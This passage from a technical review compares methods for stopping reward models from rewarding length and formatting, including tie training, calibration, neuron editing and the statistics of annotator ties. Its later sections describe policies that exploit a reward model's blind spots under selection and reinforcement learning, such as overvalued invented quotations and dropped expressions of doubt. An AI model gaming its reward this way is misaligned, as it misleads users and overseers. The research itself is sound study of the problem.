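SteerRM, which *Patterning in Practice* uses as its main comparison, takes a similar approach with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into more interpretable parts. It suppresses the parts linked to Markdown. In its best result with features found outside RM-Bench, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.5 on Easy ones.

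### The methods on one benchmark

Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with calibration and the simple length penalty on two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table also includes RM-Bench results for the other methods. The reward models and training data differ between the groups, so each method is best compared with the unmodified model in its own group, if that group has one.

| Reward model and method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard (points) |
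|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, unmodified | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 39 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 23 |
| FsfairX, calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20 |
| FsfairX, edited neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 40 |
| GRM, unmodified | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 41 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 33 |
| GRM, calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 3 |
| GRM, edited neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 39 |
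| Gemma 2 9B, unmodified | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DIR with λ = 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DIR with λ = 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 44 |

A biased reward model does well on Easy pairs partly because of its bias, so removing the bias should lower its accuracy on those pairs towards the Normal level. Shinoda and colleagues instead count it in their method's favour that this accuracy doesn't fall. Editing neurons left the gap between Easy and Hard almost unchanged, which suggests the two models still relied on style about as much as before. The team chose how many neurons to edit using ordinary RewardBench pairs, which may have favoured edits that changed little.

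Calibration nearly closed the gap for GRM but reversed it for FsfairX, which then scored the plainer style higher. The method fits a single curve to responses from many prompts, so it can misestimate how much length matters between two answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues average correlation over 33 models, which would hide such a reversal.

DIR reduced the gap to 10 points with a penalty ten times stronger than the one Li and colleagues recommend. They prefer the weaker penalty because accuracy on RewardBench drops sharply with the stronger one. But the stronger penalty slightly raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench, from 69.4% to 70.2%, so the best setting depends on which benchmark better represents the responses the reward model will score.

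The choice of method also depends on what a developer wants from the policy. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GRM's labels, the length penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate, 44.5%, but lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. Editing neurons raised the length-controlled rate to 41.9% and the ordinary rate to 50.1%, while the answers stayed as long as before.

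Ye and colleagues compared PRISM with ODIN and with RRM, whose training data include ties between borrowed answers. Policies trained with PRISM had higher win rates than those trained with either. The comparison is weak evidence about ties, because nearly all of RRM's measured gain came from its borrowed strict pairs.

The last table sets these methods beside ties.

| Method | Where it acts | What the developer must have | What it aims for |
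|---|---|---|---|
| Matching distributions (Wang and colleagues) | Training objective | Responses sorted by the feature | Same spread of scores at every value of the feature |
| DIR (Li and colleagues) | Training objective | A label for each pair and feature | Representations that don't reveal the feature |
| PRISM (Ye and colleagues) | Training objective | A number for each feature | No linear correlation |
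| ODIN | Network structure | The length of each response | No linear correlation in the quality output |
| Patterning (*Patterning in Practice*) | Weights of existing pairs | A benchmark that varies the feature | Chosen changes in benchmark losses |
| Calibration (Huang and colleagues) | Finished scores | A number for the feature and a batch of scored responses | Same average score at every value of the feature |
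| Editing neurons (Shinoda and colleagues) | Network activity during scoring | A number for each feature | No influence through the selected neurons |
| Ties | Training data | Pairs of equal quality that differ in the feature | Equal scores within each pair |

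## What does it mean when annotators call two responses equal?

The cheapest ties are the ones that annotators have already recorded. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* suggests that companies which collect ties and then leave them out of training could use them for tie training instead. But an annotator who chooses "equally good" may mean one of several things, as these answers to the question about descaling a kettle illustrate:

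| What the tie stands for | Example | Should the scores be equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Real indifference | The steps are the same, the layout differs, and the annotator doesn't care about layout | Yes |
| A difference too small to notice | One answer recommends a slightly better soaking time | Nearly |
| Merits that offset each other | One answer is more thorough and the other is easier to follow | Yes, but both merits still matter |
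| Incomparability | One answer suits an electric kettle and the other a stovetop one, and the annotator can't weigh them | Unclear |
| Two bad answers | Both recommend bleach | Only if they are equally bad |
| Disagreement averaged away | Half the annotators prefer the list and half the short answer | Only as a compromise |
| Low effort | The annotator clicks the middle option without reading | Unknown |
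| An unstable AI judge | The judge picks whichever answer comes first, in either order | Nearly, by that judge's standards |

The theory of tie training covers real indifference, and it also covers differences too small to notice, which it treats as near-ties. It doesn't cover responses whose different merits offset each other, because it assumes that tied responses match on every core feature. Moya and colleagues leave open how to obtain reliable ties at scale.

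### How often annotators record a tie

The share of ties ranges from almost none to more than a third. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 160,000 Chatbot Arena votes on text chat, web search and questions about images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a median of 11.4% for the same site, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. Chatbot Arena has offered separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", so the 30–40% figure probably counts both.

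Other tasks produce fewer ties. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), annotators chose the better of two actions in a described situation, and 7% of about 23,000 answers were neutral. For *MER 2026* (2026), a benchmark on understanding emotions, three annotators compared two descriptions of each video. They reached a consensus on 380 of 1,000 samples, and only one of the 380 was a tie. The researchers removed that tie because they considered the category ambiguous. Ties that several people agree on may be much rarer than ties from one person.

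Tang and colleagues also examined when draws happen by having GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. How close the two models were in overall rating made almost no difference. Lee, in contrast, finds that ties concentrate among closely matched models. The two studies measure closeness differently, and if Tang and colleagues' draws include "both are bad" votes, many draws would depend on the query's difficulty rather than on how the models compare.

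Draws on easy factual questions are promising for tie training because both answers are probably right and so differ only in wording, length and layout. If both consist of the same few words, though, training on them has almost no effect. Tang and colleagues found that rating systems predicted votes slightly better when they ignored draws, by 0.5–3.0% in relative terms. That result concerns which model is better overall, so a draw on an easy question can still be informative about the two responses even if it is weak evidence about the models' abilities.

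Some annotation schemes separate kinds of tie. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives annotators one option for "Tie" and another for "Both bad / cannot judge". Separating them matters because two bad answers can be bad to very different degrees, and a reward model trained to score them equally would learn to ignore how serious an error is. The second option still mixes bad answers with pairs the annotator cannot judge.

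Low-effort judgments are harder to count. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use stored information about them, discarded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. That figure may be too low, since careless answers could have passed the checks, or too high, since some of the discarded judgments had nothing to do with effort.

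### Split votes

When several people judge each pair, an average of zero can hide strong preferences. If two annotators prefer the response with a list and two prefer the shorter response, the average can be zero even though nobody is indifferent. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likewise distinguishes unanimous "tie" votes, which show shared indifference, from split votes, which reflect legitimate differences between people.

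*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often annotators disagreed in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone chose a tie or a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

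The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes, and often found more than one. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and format contributed to 20% and 32%. People therefore often split over features that developers want a reward model to ignore. Treating a split over length as a tie would push the length weight towards zero, which may be a reasonable compromise if one score must serve everyone. But it overrules both groups, and none of these annotators considered length irrelevant.

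A small panel can also split evenly when opinion isn't evenly divided. If 70% of all annotators would prefer one response, a panel of four still splits two against two 26% of the time, compared with 38% if opinion really is even. Lee similarly notes that when two models are compared, an inconclusive result often means there were too few judgments, not that the models are equal. By Lee's formula, reliably detecting a true win rate of 56% takes about 730 judgments.

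Reward models still favour one response when annotators agree that two are equal, so training has something to correct. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels. On average, it gave the response it favoured a probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 66% on pairs that most of them called a tie. For a larger public Skywork model, the figures were 84% and 76%. A language model used as a judge named a winner in 43% of the agreed ties in MultiPref and 52% of those in HelpSteer2.

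Margins are larger on split votes than on agreed ties. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged ratings gave the two responses scores that differed by 0.86 on agreed ties, 1.22 on pairs with split votes and 1.57 on agreed preferences. A developer who pooled agreed ties with split votes and then trained on the pairs with the largest margins, as Moya and colleagues propose, would therefore tend to pick the split votes.

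### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties more than fifty years ago. Chen and colleagues built two of these extensions into DPO.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges can't perceive a difference below some threshold $t$. If $m$ is the margin of response A over response B, then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(m - t), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-m - t),$$

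and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m} + 2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(A \text{ wins}).$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose $t = \ln 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 1, the chance of a tie is 42% under Rao and Kupper's model and 47% under Davidson's. At a margin of 3, the chances are 11% and 30%.

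With $\nu = 1$, Davidson's probability of a tie equals $2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$. An annotator would produce this rate of ties by judging every pair twice, with half the margin each time, and reporting a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. Davidson's model therefore also fits an annotator whose verdicts vary, while Rao and Kupper's describes one who cannot perceive small differences. In both models the probability of a tie depends only on the margin, so neither can represent incomparability or distinguish offsetting merits from indifference.

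The choice of model also determines whether discarding ties distorts the scores. Davidson's formula keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at $e^m$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so discarding ties doesn't distort them. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 4.4 times as often as B among the remaining votes when the margin is 1, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes would estimate the margin as 1.47. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias in measured preference strength from using the wrong model and proposes a correction.

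Training on a tie pushes the margin towards zero under both models, but with different strengths. At a margin of 1, the strength is 0.37 under Rao and Kupper's model and 0.12 under Davidson's, compared with an average of 0.23 for coin-flip labels. The push disappears at a margin of zero in all three cases.

### What DPO with ties learned

Chen and colleagues computed their ties instead of collecting them from annotators. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. The two versions with the most different scores became a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores became a tie. For summaries, they first trained a model with DPO on all the data, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie.

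The two versions that assign a probability to ties avoided the loss of task performance described earlier and learned to distinguish ties from clear pairs. The table shows results on held-out translations with $\beta = 0.1$. Margins are averages with standard deviations.

| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Ties recognized | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
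| DPO, ties added | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, ties added | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson version, ties added | 79.6% | 67.9% | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

(The Davidson version uses Davidson's rule to classify pairs, and the other three use Rao and Kupper's.)

For ties, the standard deviation of the margins matters more than their average. Without ties in training, DPO strongly favoured one of two almost equally good translations, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, so the average margin stayed near zero. The Rao-Kupper version reduced the spread about tenfold on ties but only threefold on clear pairs, so it did more than shrink all margins by the same factor.

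These results are less informative about spurious features. Two translations can have the same BLEURT score because their faults offset each other, as when one drops a clause and the other mistranslates a name. The summary ties were the pairs on which a trained model already had the smallest margins, so they can correct it least.

### A test with several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of interpreting annotators by using questions with several equally correct answers. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

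The score has two parts. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0 and "violet" 4.2, with the other correct colours between them, and gives the wrong answer "brown" 3.9. It passes the first part but fails the second, because violet beats brown by only 0.3 while red beats violet by 0.8. A policy trained on these scores would gain more from answering "red" instead of "violet" than from avoiding the wrong answer.

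Models that were good at recognizing quality didn't always score well on ties. In the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked first overall but scored 81.2% on the ties subset, while a model ranked third overall scored 90.6%. Another Skywork model of the same size scored 72.9%.

A model can score well on the test despite small preferences among correct answers, as long as it separates correct from incorrect answers by a larger margin, so the test could miss a modest length bonus. The test also mainly compares different correct answers, not short and long versions of the same one. A high score therefore shows that a model doesn't strongly favour some correct answers arbitrarily, but not that it ignores length. Some later work leaves the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses only the other 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases because the ties don't fit its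 evaluation.

### When a tie contains the annotator's bias

The most serious problem with recorded ties is that an annotator can call two responses equal because of the bias a developer wants to remove. The following argument is not in any of these papers.

Suppose an annotator judges responses by $q + bL$, where $q$ is quality, $L$ is length and $b$ is the annotator's taste for length. Two responses seem equal when the differences cancel:

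$$\Delta q + b\,\Delta L = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta q = -b\,\Delta L.$$

With $b = 0.5$, the annotator calls two responses equal when one is two units longer and one unit worse. Now let a reward model score responses by $w_q q + w_L L$. Its margin on such a tie is

$$w_q\,\Delta q + w_L\,\Delta L = (w_L - b\,w_q)\,\Delta L.$$

If the lengths differ, the margin is zero only when the length weight $w_L$ equals $b$ times the quality weight $w_q$. Training on these ties therefore pulls $w_L$ towards $b\,w_q$ rather than zero, so the reward model learns the annotator's preference for length.

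Such ties can damage even a reward model that has no length bias. A model with weights $(1, 0)$ on quality and length correctly scores the longer response one point lower. Training on the tie penalizes this margin, and the first update moves the weights in the direction $(-1, 2)$, which lowers the quality weight and raises the length weight.

If the strict pairs and the ties come from the same annotator, adding any number of ties leaves the length bias unchanged. The strict pairs alone already lead to weights in the ratio $1 : b$, and at those weights each of the annotator's ties has a margin of zero.

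Annotators can also prefer shorter responses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people chose the padded version only about a third of the time, which corresponds to a negative $b$. Ties from those annotators would train a reward model to penalize length.

The argument above does not rely on Moya and colleagues' assumption that spurious features don't affect human preferences ($b = 0$ in this notation). Their constructed ties avoid the problem because the two responses have equal quality by design ($\Delta q = 0$), whatever the annotators' tastes.

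Constructed ties can still be spoiled if a biased annotator checks them. The blog post on tie training suggests having a model change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then asking human or AI annotators to confirm that the two versions are equally good. Suppose the annotator with $b = 0.5$ accepts any pair whose apparent difference is below 0.5. A rewrite of exactly equal quality then passes only if its length changes by less than one unit. The check rejects the ties that differ most in length, which are the most useful ones, and may accept rewrites that are longer but worse.

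### An exchange rate

The same algebra applies when $L$ is not a spurious feature. Suppose an annotator judges responses by $a + kc$, where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is clarity. A tie between a more accurate answer and a clearer one means that $\Delta a = -k\,\Delta c$, and training on it pulls the clarity weight towards $k$ times the accuracy weight. If $k = 0.5$, the tie shows that this annotator would give up half a unit of accuracy for one unit of clarity.

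Training on this tie is useful because it teaches the reward model how to weigh one merit against the other, but the tie doesn't show that clarity is irrelevant. In general, with $n$ features, $n - 1$ ties with linearly independent feature differences determine the annotator's weights on all of them, up to a common scale. Recorded ties are therefore strong evidence of what annotators value, including things a developer wishes they didn't.

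The equation for length has the same form as the one for clarity, so the developer can't tell from the labels which features are merits and which are biases, and has to decide on other grounds. When tied responses differ in only one feature, the tie does show that the annotator gives that feature no noticeable weight, which can't be concluded from a tie between responses with offsetting differences.

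### Ties from more careful judges

In the discussion below the blog post on tie training, the commenter who described annotators judging responses at a glance suggested, as a remedy, using ties between responses that look equally good on careful inspection. In the commenter's example, careful judgments have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, against 0.8 for quick ones. One of the post's authors agreed that such ties would reduce the weight a model gives to looking good at a glance, but said that they can't make the model's judgments better than the careful ones.

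The same algebra shows how far this gets. Suppose quick annotators, with $b = 0.5$, label the strict pairs, and a careful judge with $b = 0.1$ picks the ties. Quality and length are uncorrelated in the strict pairs, with a variance of 1 each, and the length differences within ties have a variance of 5. The small-margin equation then gives these results:

| Ties as a share of the data | Length weight relative to quality weight |
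|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.25 |
| One half | 0.16 |
| Approaching all | 0.10 |

The careful ties remove most of the excess, but adding more of them never brings the ratio below 0.10. This can still be worthwhile, because careful judgments are expensive and tie training needs them for only part of the data. The careful judge may also have preferences that the quick annotators lack. If only the careful judge favors jargon, these ties would add a jargon bonus that the strict pairs didn't contain.

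### Checks that tell the cases apart

The most direct check for offsetting uses questions whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics problems. A developer takes the pairs in which exactly one response is correct and compares those that annotators called equal with the rest. Suppose the correct response is longer in 60% of all such pairs. If annotators ignore length, it should also be longer in about 60% of the ties. A clearly lower share means that extra length made up for errors. The result may not apply to open-ended questions, where annotators have no definite answer to check against and might give length more weight.

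A second check is to show annotators pairs that differ only in length or layout. If they usually choose "equal", that feature probably doesn't bias their other ties much. If they lean towards one version, their preference shows the sign of $b$. This works only if rewriting the response hasn't added or removed information.

Instructions can prevent some offsetting. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* tells its annotators to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses are otherwise tied, so length can't make up for an error. But annotators may break a tie in correctness by choosing the response they find more pleasant, and the pair then enters the data as a strict preference for style. Recording the correctness verdict before asking for a tie-break would preserve these pairs as ties. Separate ratings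 for accuracy, completeness and clarity would also reveal ties in which a strength in one offset a weakness in another.

A developer can test for incomparability by slightly improving one of the two tied responses and asking again. If the responses were exactly equal, the improved one should now win. If the annotator still can't choose, the original difference may have been too small to notice, or the responses may be hard to compare. Larger improvements help separate these cases, because they soon make an unnoticed difference noticeable, while incomparable responses can stay tied through quite large changes. An annotator who isn't reading will keep choosing the middle option even when one response is plainly wrong.

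Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice helps to identify unstable judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, and they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on strong ones. Many slight preferences may therefore be near-ties, and some ties would probably become preferences on another day. A tie is better evidence of equality when the same person reports it twice.

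Repeating a comparison with an AI judge means swapping the order of the two responses. Suppose the judge adds a bonus $p$ to the score of whichever response comes first. Its verdict changes with the order exactly when the two scores differ by less than $p$ before the bonus, so the bonus acts like Rao and Kupper's threshold. Those scores still include the judge's preference for length, so a changed verdict is not evidence that the two responses are equal in quality.

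When annotators split on a pair, votes across many items can show whether the split comes from noise or from conflicting preferences. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics, includes a test based on cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles are rarer than in random rankings if raters share one order of preference but apply it noisily, and more common if they form factions with opposed tastes. If raters share an order, an evenly split pair is probably a near-tie, and random labels are reasonable. If they form factions, a developer who used random labels would be averaging over people who want different things.

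## When does teaching a reward model to ignore a feature do harm or fail?

Training on ties can make a reward model worse even if every tie is truly equal and free of the annotator bias described above. A tie shows only that a difference didn't matter between two particular answers to one prompt. The reward model has to generalize to other prompts and answers, and it may generalize too far or not far enough.

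### When the user asks for a certain length

The short kettle answer and the long list are equally good if the user only asks how to descale a kettle. The short answer is better if the user adds "in one sentence", and the list is probably better if the user asks for a detailed guide. Format can matter too, since code needs line breaks and a user who asks for a table should get one.

Suppose one prompt in five asks for detail, and annotators reward length only on those prompts. In the small-margin model with $\beta = 2$, let the right length weight be 0.10 on those prompts and 0 on ordinary ones. A reward model with a single length weight learns the average, 0.02. If ties from ordinary prompts then make up a quarter of the data, with the same variance of 5 as before, the weight falls to 0.0075. That is better for ordinary prompts but worse for prompts that ask for detail, where the weight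 was already far too low.

A reward model with a separate length weight for each kind of prompt would learn 0.10 for prompts that ask for detail and 0 for ordinary prompts, and ties from ordinary prompts would change neither weight. Ties would do harm only if the developer made them without reading the prompts. If a fifth of the ties came from prompts that ask for detail, the weight for those prompts would fall from 0.10 to 0.0375. A neural network can learn separate weights, a single shared weight, or something in between, and ties from ordinary prompts don't favour separate weights.

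In Moya and colleagues' experiments, lobby size and blue diamonds never matter to the user, so the experiments couldn't reveal this problem. It has appeared with other methods. Patterning, for example, did the most damage on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the longer response is the right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues examined two other methods: balancing the data by length, and giving the network separate outputs for length and quality. Both reduced the correlation between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

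A developer could teach the distinction by pairing the same two kettle answers with three prompts. The answers tie under the plain question, the short answer wins under "in one sentence", and the list wins under "give me a detailed guide". The two pairs with a winner push a single length weight in opposite directions, so their effects cancel out. The reward model can fit both only by learning how length interacts with the instruction.

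### Reward models that penalize correct answers for being long

Fein and colleagues tested whether efforts to remove length bias can go too far. They had a Llama model solve each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, 100 times. For each problem, they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be at least two to three times longer with the same answer. The rewritten solutions averaged 477 words.

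They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. A reward model that ignored length would do equally well on both. The table also gives the results after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
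|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The older model favours length, while all four newer ones penalize it. The AllenAI model does worst, losing 25 points when the correct solution is long. A reader might well prefer a concise solution to a padded one, but not when only the padded one is correct.

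Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove a preference for verbose answers, though no experiment isolates that cause. As explained earlier, ties that differ only in length shouldn't have this effect, but near-ties can if the longer response also tends to be slightly better.

The correction doesn't require retraining. It changes $h$, the internal representation that the reward model's last layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues average $h$ over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct ones, and take the direction $p$ from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from every response:

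$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

After this step, verbose and concise correct solutions have the same average representation. If the last layer is linear, they also have the same average score, though individual pairs can still differ. The method can remove a penalty as well as a bonus, and for the AllenAI model it reduced the gap from 25 points to 6. The reduction suggests that the gap came mostly from length, not from mistakes that the rewriting introduced.

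Teaching a reward model to ignore length can remove a bias without making the model accurate. After the correction, the older model no longer favours long solutions, but it picks the correct solution less than half of the time because it could never tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems.

A correction derived from one kind of prompt may also not suit another. All three Skywork models penalized verbose mathematics solutions, but they tended to score longer answers higher on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts. For those prompts, Fein and colleagues derived a new direction from open-ended answers. When they applied the mathematics direction to RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. They interpret this as a reduced penalty on long answers. That may be right, but the correlation was already positive, and it can't show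 whether long answers deserved higher scores.

Whether a reward model should favour agreement with the user depends on whether the user is right, rather than on any instruction in the prompt. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding a suggested answer to each question and removing the direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing. On one set of questions, the 8B Skywork model built on Qwen accepted a wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time before the change and 16.0% after it. But when the model would have been wrong without a suggestion, a correct one helped 57.0% of the time before the change and only 16.8% after it. Equal-quality pairs can't easily fix this either, since an answer that agrees with a factual claim and one that disagrees are rarely equally good.

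### Blindness to changes that matter

Image classifiers can be too invariant as well as too sensitive. A classifier is too sensitive if a change that people barely notice alters its answer. The usual defence is to train it to give the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a training image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite error, in which a small change makes people label the image differently but leaves the classifier's answer the same.

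The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its original label for 87% of test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images. The proof was correct, but the edits had changed the right label for many images.

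Classifiers without a defence made this error less often. On images that an automated search had turned into other digits, an undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8–27% for five classifiers built to resist small changes. The problem doesn't show up on the ordinary test set because it contains few such images.

The error arises because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. A few strokes can turn a 3 into a 5, while a larger smudge leaves it a 3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches human labels is as hard as the classification task.

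Text has the same problem. Changing "rinse it twice" to "don't rinse it" alters few words, and a faithful paraphrase may alter nearly all of them. If a developer treated all pairs that differ by only a few words as ties, the reward model would learn to ignore some serious errors. A rule that identified ties correctly for every prompt would have to measure quality, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

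Truly equal ties don't contain that mistake, and in the linear theory, ties that match on every core feature never directly change the core weights. A network might still generalize too far. For example, after training on many ties between answers that divide the same procedure into different numbers of steps, it could become less likely to detect a missing step. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase-trained model, which lost accuracy on the original pairs, may be a mild case of this, but their experiment doesn't settle the question. Moya and colleagues didn't test whether tie training makes a reward model miss small errors in ordinary text.

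Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers on slightly rotated and shifted digits, changes that don't matter. These classifiers agreed with people more often, but the ones also trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended classifier. Adding correct examples of what to ignore therefore didn't fully repair the damage from a rule that was too broad.

### What happens when someone selects for high scores

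In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a study from May 2026, used this method with five reward models, each choosing among 64 responses per prompt, to test Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the average score of responses of similar length.

On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration seemed to work. When the researchers pooled the responses to all prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so they also calculated the correlation for each prompt separately and then averaged the results:

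| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, all four newer models ended up tending to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation between length and score was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, all four ended up tending to score longer answers higher, and the correlation was further from zero than before in all of them.

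Pooling probably explains both results. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long answers may also receive higher scores, so the calibration subtracts too much for length. On GSM8K, harder problems have longer solutions and probably lower scores, so the calibration adds points for length. The bias during selection was therefore a new one created by the correction, not the original one returning, and the pooled figure didn't show it.

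Opposite biases can also cancel out in measures of social bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models favoured anti-stereotypical sentences about race and religion but stereotypical ones about gender and profession. Averaging over all four categories made these models look nearly neutral.

Even a correlation of −0.228 between score and length can make the selected responses noticeably shorter. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution, the best-scoring of 64 responses is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average score and would be about half a standard deviation shorter than the average response. Calibration had a modest effect on quality. Responses chosen by the calibrated reward models had length-controlled win rates between 48.2% and 51.2% against those chosen by the uncorrected models. On GSM8K,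 average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the AllenAI model lost 3.6 points.

Each tie compares two responses to the same prompt, so tie training avoids the pooling error. But it has another weakness under selection, because the search finds responses unlike those in the training ties. Suppose 1% of responses contain an odd trait that the reward model overvalues, such as an invented quotation. Only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs would include that trait, so ties made from such pairs would rarely correct the error. But a set of 64 responses has a 47% chance of containing the trait at least once, and if the reward model overvalues it enough, a response with the trait will score highest. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the policy learns to produce the trait more often.

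### When another feature takes over

Making a reward model ignore one feature can also leave a policy free to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty on each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed at about 61%. But on open trivia questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%.

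The researchers suspect that the policy dropped expressions of doubt because they add words and reward models score them lower. Fein and colleagues provide good evidence for the lower scores, finding that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". But the training experiment didn't directly test whether a reward for confidence caused the change. It used only one reward model and one policy, and the 95% interval for the lower trivia score runs from 29% to 52%. A length penalty also rewards the policy for being brief, whereas ties only remove the reward for being long.

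But the linear theory predicts a similar effect for ties. In an earlier example, ties that differed only in length raised the weight on lists.

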